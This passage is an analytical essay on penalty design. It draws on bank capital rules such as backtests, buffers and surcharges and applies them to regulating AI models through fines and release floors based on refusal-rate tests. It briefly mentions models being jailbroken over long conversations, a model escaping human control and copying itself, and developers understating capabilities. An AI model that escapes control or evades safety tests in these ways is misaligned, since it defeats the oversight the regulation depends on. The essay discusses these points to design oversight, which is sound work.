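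*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2015) argues that some of the understatement was deliberate. It covers 18 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. An accurate model should have exceptions on 1% of days however much capital the bank has, but banks had more exceptions after their capital fell. When a bank's capital was lower by one standard deviation, it had 1.32 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with a quarterly average of 0.62. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

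Banks have an incentive to understate their risk partly because doing so saves capital immediately, while any penalty comes several quarters later, when capital may be cheaper. A fine for an AI developer has the same weakness if it comes after the developer has used an inflated score to raise money or win a market.

The line between the green and yellow zones also seems to matter. Banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank entering the yellow zone faces most of the penalty at once, in extra scrutiny, paperwork and capital, and then has less to lose from further exceptions. The multipliers fit this explanation, since the fifth exception adds 0.20 to the current multiplier, while each of the next four adds 0.04 to 0.07.

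A bank with five recent exceptions may have a worse model than one with four, which could explain some of the difference, but model quality is unlikely to change fivefold between four exceptions and five. A stepped penalty with a large first step can therefore weaken marginal deterrence, as a flat fine does.

### Five categories for weak banks

The backtest penalises a bank for measuring its risk badly. Other rules apply when the bank has too little capital. In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, and many of them ran up larger losses. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called *prompt corrective action*, which specifies the actions regulators take as a bank's capital falls.

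| Category | CET1 ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to 4.5% | Must file a recovery plan and limit growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulator must go further, for example by forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
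| Critically undercapitalised | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Banks also have to meet other capital ratios, and the worst result determines the category. The steps restrict the regulator as well as the bank, because the regulator has to act at each level even if it would rather wait, and must normally close the bank while it still has some capital left to cover losses.

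Hundreds of banks failed after 2008. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital ratios are slow to show trouble. A bank can hold bad loans for a long time before it records the losses, so it may already be beyond rescue when its ratio triggers a response. More steps in the scale of penalties would not have helped much, because the ratio would still have fallen too late.

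### A buffer that banks may use

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a *capital conservation buffer* of 2.5% CET1 to the 4.5% minimum. Banks build it up in good years and can run it down when they make losses. A bank whose capital has fallen into the buffer range can operate as normal but has to keep more of its earnings. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* gives the schedule, which the last column applies to a bank that earns $1 billion.

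| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | 0% | $1bn |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% | $600m |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% | $400m |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% | $200m |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | 0 |

Payouts include dividends, share buybacks, discretionary bonuses and interest on a type of bond that lets the bank skip payments. Investors in these bonds therefore have a reason to worry as soon as the bank gets close to 7%. A bank can pay out more than the limit if it raises new capital equal to the excess.

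The Committee wanted the limits at the top of the range to be "minimal", so that banks would not treat 7% as a new minimum. But the first step is the largest here too. A bank that drops just below 7% loses 40% of its payout, and it loses another 20% at each later step.

The definition of earnings can make the first step even larger. A bank that made no profit can pay out nothing anywhere in the buffer, because even the highest limit is 60% of earnings. A bank is most likely to enter the buffer after losses, so the graduated schedule may become a complete ban just when it starts to apply.

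The United States had a similar problem. Its rule, set out in the eCFR (the official online text of federal regulations), limits a bank's payouts based on its buffer at the end of the previous quarter and its "eligible retained income". That income was originally the last four quarters' profit minus what the bank had already paid out, so a bank that earned $1 billion a quarter and paid out all of it had no eligible income. If its buffer then fell just below the top of the range, the bank could pay out 60% of its eligible income, which was zero. Regulators noticed the problem in March 2020 and changed the definition to at least an average quarter's profit, which would let the same bank pay out $600 million.

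### What banks did in 2020

When the pandemic began, regulators in many countries publicly urged banks to use their buffers to keep lending. Banks needed little of them to absorb losses, because government support kept most borrowers from defaulting. But the banks whose capital was closest to the top of the buffer acted as if they must not fall below it.

Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021), economists at the Federal Reserve, compared American banks' lending to small and medium-sized companies. Banks that entered the pandemic with capital close to the buffer cut their loan commitments by about 1.4% more per quarter than banks with capital well above it, and were about 4% more likely to end an existing relationship with a borrower. In *Caution: Do Not Cross!* (2022), Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that euro-area banks with little room above their buffers also lent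 less, even after allowing for government support, and that companies that couldn't borrow elsewhere cut jobs.

Neither study observed many banks inside the buffer, so they can't show how the payout limits would have worked there. Banks may also have held back because they expected larger losses than they had. And the payout limits may not have been the main deterrent, since several regulators were already restricting dividends and buybacks for all large banks. Investors and rating agencies might punish a bank for entering the buffer at all, and no bank could be sure how quickly its supervisor would want the buffer rebuilt. Under the rules, supervisors are to have banks rebuild their buffers "over an appropriate timeframe" and may set time limits case by case.

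Damage to reputation may have added a sudden penalty at the top of the gradual one, as it seems to have done for American carmakers under the fuel economy standard. If an AI regulator published a "warning range" just below 95%, customers might avoid every model in it.

Regulators have had more success with a buffer they can lower. The countercyclical buffer lets them require up to another 2.5% of capital while credit is growing dangerously fast. An increase normally takes up to a year to apply, but a reduction applies at once, and banks can then use the capital without entering a restricted range. The Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero in March 2020, and later adopted 2% as its normal rate so that it would have something to cut in the next crisis. Banks seem more willing to use their capital when regulators lower the requirement than when regulators assure them that they may fall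 below it.

### A healthy ratio before a collapse

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Its last annual report showed a CET1 ratio of about 12%. The bank was well capitalised under prompt corrective action and far above the top of its buffer, so it faced no penalty under either system.

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It recorded most of them at their original cost, on the grounds that it would hold them until they matured. By the end of 2022 these bonds were worth about $15 billion less than they had cost, almost as much as the bank's entire equity of $16 billion. Banks don't have to subtract such losses from their capital. The bank also held other bonds that it could sell at any time, and it used an option, described by the training site IB Interview Questions, to leave the losses on those out of its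 capital too. When depositors learned of the problem, they withdrew $42 billion in a day.

Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed in the same spring as Silicon Valley Bank, were also well capitalised on paper. No penalty schedule would have made a difference, because the penalties depend on a capital ratio that did not reflect the fall in bond prices or the risk of a sudden run. The March 2026 capital proposals would end large regional banks' option to leave unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities out of capital, but Silicon Valley Bank's larger losses were on bonds it planned to hold to maturity.

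The AI equivalent would be a model that refuses 99% of the dangerous requests in the official test but can be persuaded to answer the same requests over a long conversation. The developer would owe nothing under any penalty based on that test.

### Surcharges for the largest banks

The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy, so the largest banks must hold extra capital, called a surcharge. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), an American bank receives a score based on its size, its ties to other financial companies, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. A bank that scores 130 points or more must hold a surcharge of at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which rises by half a percentage point for every additional 100 points.

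The US calculates a second score, which replaces the category for how hard a bank is to replace with one for reliance on short-term borrowing. The bank must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. In Cooter's terms, the surcharge is a price and not a sanction, because being a large bank is legal.

The capital requirement jumps at the start of each 100-point band. For a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving from 629 points to 630 raises the requirement by $7.5 billion, while moving from 530 to 629 doesn't change it. The extra capital still belongs to the bank's shareholders, but if they expect a return five percentage points higher than lenders do, it costs the bank $375 million a year.

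Banks also know that many of the figures behind their score describe a single day, 31 December. Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019) that the most important banks reduce a range of activities at the end of the year, which lowers their surcharges. Banks also shrink their balance sheets at year-end for other reasons, such as taxes and quieter markets, so the fall alone is weak evidence that they are trying to lower their scores. Stronger evidence is that the fall was larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at those that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. In the US, Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that the largest banks lowered their scores mainly by cutting their derivatives contracts in the fourth quarter.

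These reductions are legal and the reported figures are true. The reductions can still do harm, because the surcharge understates the risk for the rest of the year and the largest banks all withdraw from the same markets in the same weeks.

### The Federal Reserve's proposed changes

The Fed proposed two remedies in March 2026. The first is to average more of the indicators over the year, using daily or monthly values. If a bank cut its score by 60 points for the last week of December, a year-end measurement would fall by the full 60 points, while a daily average would fall by only about one. The other is to narrow the bands of the second score, so that each step is smaller. A 2023 proposal, which the Fed has now withdrawn, would have raised the surcharge by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score. For the bank in the example, the largest jump would then have been $1.5 billion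 instead of $7.5 billion, with the same surcharge on average.

Narrower bands spread the incentive to lower the score across all banks, as a graduated penalty does, rather than removing it. Averaging makes a temporary reduction nearly worthless, so it seems the more important of the two changes.

The proposal would also reduce the surcharges themselves. The second score uses fixed weights from 2015, so it rises as the economy grows and prices increase. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the second scores of the eight US banks that owe a surcharge rose by 18% in total, while their first scores, which compare them with banks worldwide, fell by 3%. The Fed would divide most of the weights by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for economic growth. A bank with 600 points, 120 of them for short-term borrowing, would drop to about 520 if its short-term borrowing points stayed the same,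 and its surcharge would fall from 3% to 2.5% under the existing bands.

Correcting for growth is reasonable, since a bank that grows in line with the economy has not become more important. But correcting for growth and smoothing the steps are separate decisions, and combining them in one proposal makes it harder to see how much of the relief comes from each. An AI penalty based on the number of dangerous requests answered would need a similar correction, or a developer's penalty would rise simply because more people used AI.

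The changes were close to final in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the main capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman: Fed Set to Finalize 'Basel' Bank Capital Rules by End of Year*). The surcharge rule was also due shortly but had no date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). In the meantime, six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel standard, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

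### From capital to refusal rates

An AI regulator could copy the backtest almost unchanged. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, the regulator could check the claim with 250 new ones. If these requests are independent, the Committee's probabilities apply exactly. The regulator could accept the claim if the model answers up to four of them, require extra safeguards and an explanation for five to nine, and presume the claim is false at ten or more. The penalty would then depend on how far the developer had overstated the model's safety, which would give the developer a reason to report a modest score honestly.

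The regulator could also collect data faster than bank supervisors, who get only one observation per trading day. It could ask a model 2,500 questions in an afternoon. With a single threshold of 45 dangerous answers, an accurate developer would fail less than once in a thousand tests, and one whose true rate was 97% would pass less than once in a thousand. A 98% model would still pass about a fifth of the time. The Committee's reason for rejecting a single threshold is therefore weaker for AI, as far as sampling error goes. Bias is a bigger problem than sampling error, because two graders may disagree about whether a model's answer was dangerous, whereas a bank's accountants record a trading loss in dollars.

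Capital, unlike a refusal rate, is a stock of money that absorbs losses. A bank that fails the backtest must hold more of it, which protects depositors even if the bank never fixes its risk model. A fine on an AI developer protects people only if it leads the developer to make its model safer. The nearest equivalent to extra capital would be a restriction that reduces harm while the safety shortfall lasts, such as closer monitoring of users or limits on who can use the model, with tighter restrictions for larger shortfalls.

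Capital also absorbs losses that nobody foresaw. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 12% can survive a loss of several percent of its risk-weighted assets, whether from bad loans, fraud or a lawsuit. A refusal rate of 99% applies only to the kinds of request in the test and gives no protection against a new method of attack.

Regulators let banks run down their buffers in a recession because forcing them to rebuild capital at once would reduce lending and make the recession worse. A developer cannot build up safety in good years to use later, because a model's refusal of 99% of dangerous requests last year does not offset the ones it answers this year. A range just below the standard may make sense as an allowance for measurement error, but the argument for letting banks stay in such a range does not apply to developers.

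## Combining a graduated penalty with a hard limit

A regulator can use both designs in one schedule by ignoring small shortfalls that measurement error might explain, fining larger ones in proportion to their size, and banning the release of any model that scores below a *floor*. The US fee for truck engines that miss an emissions standard is a working precedent, and the zones of the Basel backtest are similar.

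### The combined schedule

Suppose again that the standard for refusing dangerous requests is 95% and the rate is $10 million per point, and that the floor is 85%. On a 300-question test, a margin of two points covers most bad luck. If m is the measured score, the developer:

- pays nothing if m is 93 or more;
- pays $10 million × (93 − m) if m is at least 85 but less than 93;
- may not release the model if m is below 85.

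The margin protects developers that comply. A developer whose model has a true refusal rate of 95% now expects to pay less than $0.5 million, compared with $5 million if charging starts at 95%. But the margin also weakens the incentive to reach the standard. The low-cost developer from the earlier examples would aim for a little over 92% instead of 93.6%. If the regulator kept the margin and raised the standard to 97%, charging would start at 95% again, as in the original schedule.

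Another option is to charge for the whole distance from 95% once a score falls below 93%. The developer of a model at 92.9% would then owe $21 million, while the developer of one at 93% would owe nothing. This penalises clear failures more heavily, but it gives developers a reason to aim for 93% rather than 95%.

### The jump at the floor

The ban still creates a jump in the penalty at 85%. Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from its model before any fine. At 85% it pays $80 million and keeps $220 million, but just below 85% the ban leaves it with nothing. A tenth of a point can therefore be worth $220 million, more than the developer could gain by faking a pass under the flat $100 million fine.

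A steeper rate just above the floor shrinks the jump in the penalty at the floor. In the last column of this table, each point below 90% costs $40 million instead of $10 million.

| Measured score | $10m per point throughout | $40m per point below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0 | 0 |
| 92% | $10m | $10m |
| 90% | $30m | $30m |
| 87% | $60m | $150m |
| 85% | $80m | $230m |
| Extra loss just below 85% | $220m | $70m |

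The steeper rate also leads to more improvement. With exact scores, the high-cost developer, which starts at 85%, would stop at 87.5% under the single rate and at 90% under the steeper one. A rate of $54 million per point below 90% would make the fine at the floor equal to the developer's earnings, so the jump would disappear.

However, no penalty schedule set in dollars removes the jump for every developer. At $40 million per point, a developer that expects to earn only $100 million would withdraw its model at about 88%, while one that expects $2 billion would still lose $1.77 billion at the floor. Setting the rate as a share of the model's revenue would reduce this difference. A steeper rate also overcharges developers unless each point does more harm near the floor, the condition under which Weitzman's argument supports a limit.

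American accident law has a similar jump. Courts in many states once gave nothing to accident victims who were even slightly at fault. Kolber recounts how most states switched, over several decades, to reducing the payment in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. But some kept a cut-off, so the victim gets nothing unless the defendant was more than half at fault. For a loss of $1 million, moving the defendant's share from 50% to 51% raises the payment from zero to $510,000.

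### Sample size and confidence limits

Measurement error matters most near the 85% floor, where a small difference in score can decide whether a model is banned. On a 300-question test, a model with a true refusal rate of 83% has a 20% chance of scoring at least 85% and avoiding the ban, while a model with a true rate of 87% has a 13% chance of being banned. With 3,000 questions, both chances are well below 1%.

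The regulator also has to decide whether to judge the score itself or a *confidence limit*, the highest or lowest true rate that is reasonably consistent with the result. As with the guard bands described earlier, it could impose a fine only if the upper limit is below 95%, and allow a release only if the lower limit is above 85%. At 95% confidence, a release would then require at least 266 refusals out of 300 (88.7%), or 2,583 out of 3,000 (86.1%). These limits account for sampling error but not for a biased grader.

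The hard limit and the graduated fine give developers opposite preferences about the size of the test. A larger test makes it easier for a good model to clear the floor, but it also shrinks the margin that protects its developer from a fine. Suppose a model has a true refusal rate of 91%, and the margin is always 1.64 standard errors. Its developer would expect to pay about $33 million after a test of 3,000 questions but only $14 million after one of 100. The regulator should therefore set a minimum number of questions. It can let developers pay for more, as long as every answer counts towards both the fine and the release decision.

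### Raising the rate for repeated failure

A developer might pay the fine with every release and never improve. To prevent this, the regulator could raise the rate with each release, for example from $10 million per point to $15 million and then $20 million. At those rates, the high-cost developer would improve to 87.5%, 88.75% and 90%.

Escalating the fine makes it more of a sanction, in Cooter's terms. A sanction rises for deliberate and repeated violations, whereas a price doesn't depend on the payer's intentions or on how often they pay it. Parking fines rarely rise for repeat offenders, and most judges treat them as prices. Penalties for drunk driving do rise, because drivers aren't supposed to decide that driving drunk is worth the penalty. If the first rate already equals the harm, a higher one makes developers spend more on safety than the extra safety is worth. Escalation therefore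 makes the most sense if the regulator suspects that its first rate was too low or wants to treat persistent failure as forbidden.

A rule that counts failures will also catch some developers that meet the standard but release many models. Even with the two-point margin, a developer that always meets the standard exactly has a 5% chance of failing each test. Over ten releases, it has a 40% chance of failing at least once and a 9% chance of failing at least twice. The regulator could count only clear failures, such as scores below 91%, which a model with a true score of 95% gets in roughly one test in a thousand. It would also have to define a repeat failure, because developers update their models so often that a second failure might come from a slightly changed version of the first model.

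### Several metrics at once

Separate floors for each test can prevent an average score from hiding one dangerous failure. Suppose each of four tests has a standard of 95% and a floor of 85%. Model A, from the earlier example, scores 99% on three tests and 83% on the fourth, while Model B scores 92% on all four. The table leaves out the margin for error.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
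| $10m per point on the average score | 0 | $30m |
| $10m per point on the average shortfall | $30m | $30m |
| Separate floors of 85% | Banned | Allowed |

Averaging the scores lets Model A's surplus points on the other tests offset its failure. Averaging the shortfalls prevents this, because a score above the standard counts as a shortfall of zero. But the fine is then the same for both models, even if Model A's failure concerns biological weapons. The regulator could give that test more weight, but only a separate floor guarantees that neither money nor success on other tests can make up for the failure. The floor can also be higher for biological weapons than for minor fraud.

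Each extra floor raises the chance of banning a safe model by mistake. If a safe model has a 2% chance of failing each of ten independent floors, it has about an 18% chance of failing at least one. To reduce this risk, the regulator can put more questions on each test, or reserve floors for the few dangers that justify a ban and use fines for the rest.

Courts may also give yes-or-no answers so often because they have to weigh several criteria. According to the editors' *Introduction* to a 2021 issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* on legal discontinuity, Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni argue that this will continue because intermediate cases that differ in several ways don't fit on a single scale. A regulator has the same problem with Models A and B, because it can't say which is safer without deciding how much worse one kind of failure is than another. Separate floors avoid part of this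 judgement, whereas a fine based on all four tests requires all of it.

### The case for sharp lines

A sharp line is easy to state and to apply. Even Kolber, who generally favours smoother laws, accepts that this can be reason enough to use one. For example, American police generally need a warrant to arrest someone for a minor crime but not for a felony. The seriousness of crimes varies by degree, but officers need a rule they can use on the spot, and Kolber finds it hard to think of a better one.

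The ease of applying a hard limit can also hide the fact that it is set in the wrong place. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* (Eisenberg, 2021) discusses the traditional rule that a killer provoked into a sudden rage may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder, but only if the killer had no time to cool off. The rule is fairly easy to administer, but it favoured husbands who killed on discovering adultery over abused women who waited until their husbands were asleep. A minimum refusal rate tested only in English would be just as easy to apply, but a model could meet it and still answer dangerous requests in other languages.

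Eisenberg accepts that smooth penalties are preferable in criminal law but doubts that they are fully achievable. One obstacle is the gap between prison and freedom, which Kolber also noted, though some places have narrowed it. In Rhode Island, eligible offenders can choose electronically monitored house arrest for twice the length of their prison term, and all of them had chosen it since the programme began in 1989. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer whose model falls just below the floor serve a few vetted customers under close monitoring.

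Stigma is harder to adjust. Eisenberg describes it as "either on or off", because employers and landlords may reject anyone with a felony conviction, whether for drug possession or a violent assault. People convicted of different crimes can therefore face the same lasting exclusion, even if their sentences were graduated. An AI regulator might reduce this effect by publishing the score and its margin of error instead of just "pass" or "fail", though customers could still set their own cutoff.

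A ban also signals that some conduct is unacceptable even if the offender is willing to pay for it, which a fine alone may not. Responding to a similar argument about the names of crimes, Kolber argues that a label can't send an accurate message if nobody has a sound basis for deciding who deserves it, and that a precise punishment usually sends a clearer message than the name of the offence. For AI, a floor at 85% is useful as a signal only if the regulator can explain why 84% is unacceptable.

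Another argument for sharp lines, that they leave less room to bargain, holds only for developers whose scores are far from the line. Under a flat fine, developers just below the threshold gain the most from disputing or inflating their scores. A graduated penalty gives every developer below the standard a reason to dispute its score, but a smaller one. Discretion probably creates more room to bargain than the shape of the penalty does, because a regulator with a published formula has less to negotiate than one that can choose any fine up to a maximum.

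Kolber's main reply to defenders of sharp lines is that misplacing one is dangerous. His example is a man named Smith, who offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. The law set a minimum of 30 years in prison for "using" such a weapon in a drug crime, so Smith faced that minimum only if trading the weapon counted as using it. Lower courts had disagreed on this question, and the Supreme Court held that trading counted, without considering the length of the sentence.

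This objection also applies to the floor in the combined schedule. If the right floor is 84% and the regulator chooses 85%, a developer at 84.5% loses $300 million in earnings when it should have paid an $85 million fine. But the error affects only models between 84% and 85%. The regulator can limit the damage by setting the floor where few models are likely to score and using the graduated fine where most are likely to score.

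### When a fine becomes a fee

A developer may come to see a fine as a fee for permission to fall short. The best-known evidence is from day-care centres in Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found that significantly more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, and that lateness did not fall when the fine ended. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, six centres in Haifa introduced the fine and later removed it, while four others served as a comparison. In their 1998 draft, Gneezy and Rustichini reported four weeks of observation without a fine, followed by twelve weeks with one.

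One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Another is that they learned from the fine how mild the consequences were. Either could explain why lateness stayed high afterwards.

Later researchers used online surveys to ask people about the day-care case and a similar one about income tax. Contrary to the day-care result, respondents said they would comply more when there was a fine, and they went back to their original answers when it ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines displaced social motives. But surveys measure what people say they would do, and the day-care study covered only ten centres, so it is still unclear when a fine backfires.

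A fine is probably less likely to increase violations among AI developers than among parents. The day-care fine was 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, while a developer could owe tens of millions of dollars under the combined schedule. Companies also tend to calculate the cost of a fine from the start, as BMW and Mercedes seem to have done with American fuel economy fines. But a developer's employees may push for safety because they think it is right, and a small fine could weaken their case by letting managers treat the shortfall as paid for.

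Setting the rate equal to the harm limits this problem, because a developer that treats the fine as a fee still pays for all the harm its shortfall causes. A very low trial rate is riskier. If the day-care result applies to companies, developers might get used to paying, and removing the fine would not restore their earlier behaviour. The floor is a further safeguard, since no developer can pay to release a model below it.

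### Two models of AI regulation

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a formal model of AI safety rules. In it, a general developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Each can spend money to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both of them.

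A weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. In one of the paper's examples, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without any rule and only 0.49 if the specialist must reach 0.49. Suppose the two developers split the revenue equally. Under the paper's formulas, without a rule, the general developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25. With the rule, the general developer can do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The general developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost zero. The specialist stays because it would earn nothing by leaving.

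Minimums for both companies can help. If the general developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, which is more than it would earn without regulation. Both would like to promise this much spending, but neither can trust the other to follow through unless the law requires it.

These results assume that buyers pay more for safety, that everyone can measure it exactly, and that each further improvement costs more than the last. The minimum is also absolute: a company must meet it or leave the market, so Laufer and colleagues don't test whether a graduated penalty would backfire too. A simple extension of the example suggests it could. If the specialist pays 0.2 for each unit of safety below 0.49, the general developer cuts its contribution from 0.25 to 0.14, and the specialist still stops at 0.49. The general developer shifts less of the work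 than under the absolute minimum, but the product is no safer. For AI misuse, this is a reason to apply the schedule to companies that build the underlying models as well as those that sell applications.

The other model, in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), is of a proposal for governments to license private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. A regulator can pay for good testing, which catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, or do almost nothing and catch none. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to be safe.

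Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators in every case except when they miss an unsafe company. Paying a bounty only for each unsafe company caught fails because good testing deters companies from being unsafe, which leaves the regulator with nobody to catch. In the example, good testing costs 1 and the bounty is 1.2. A careful regulator paid only for catches deters everyone, earns no bounties and loses 1, so regulators stop testing and companies become unsafe again. Under the recommended scheme, the careful regulator earns 0.2 after the cost of testing, while the careless one earns nothing.

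In Bova and colleagues' model, a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows its work, in the main example to half the speed of a safe company. They also consider milder and harsher sanctions and find that the sanction has to be harsher when detection is less likely. They think it unrealistic to shut a powerful company out of the market, but would not rule it out for something truly reckless. However, companies in the model are either safe or unsafe, so the sanction can't depend on how far a company falls short. The model also requires a government that can find out what the private regulators missed.

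The result about bounties still applies to the combined schedule. A testing company that earned a share of each fine would have a reason to exaggerate shortfalls, and it would lose income as models improved. It seems better to pay the tester a fixed fee that it has to return if a later audit finds a serious error.

### Frequent, severe and irreversible harm

The harm determines how much of the schedule should be graduated. Insulting answers, for example, do frequent but minor harm. If a service gives a billion answers a year and each insulting one does $1 of harm, each percentage point of insulting answers does $10 million of harm a year, and the regulator can charge that rate. It can also measure the share precisely from real use. If 2% of 100,000 sampled answers are insulting, the standard error is 0.04 points, so the schedule needs almost no margin for sampling error and perhaps no floor.

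For rare, severe misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, the regulator has to rely mainly on the floor, because a fine can't compensate for mass deaths. It might set the standard at 99.9% and the floor at 99%, with fines that rise steeply between them. To show with 95% confidence that a model is above the floor, a developer would need 299 independent questions without a dangerous answer, or 473 with only one. Showing that it meets the standard would take 2,995 questions without a dangerous answer. Enforcing the floor is therefore much easier than telling whether a model above it deserves a fine.

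Some capabilities could do irreversible harm, such as a model's ability to escape human control and copy itself to other computers. A fine for each point of capability makes little sense for these, because after a catastrophe there may be nobody to pay or collect it. The regulator needs a limit that applies before release, and should compare that limit with the highest capability consistent with the test results. A model that fails all of ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it failed all of 50 attempts, that upper bound would fall to 6%.

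The graduated penalty can consist of duties instead of fines. As a model approaches the limit, the developer might first have to restrict it to vetted users, then protect its weights more strictly, and then keep it off the market. If these duties start early enough, crossing the limit adds less to the developer's costs, so the developer gains less by making the model look weaker than it is. Fines would still be useful against developers that hide test results.
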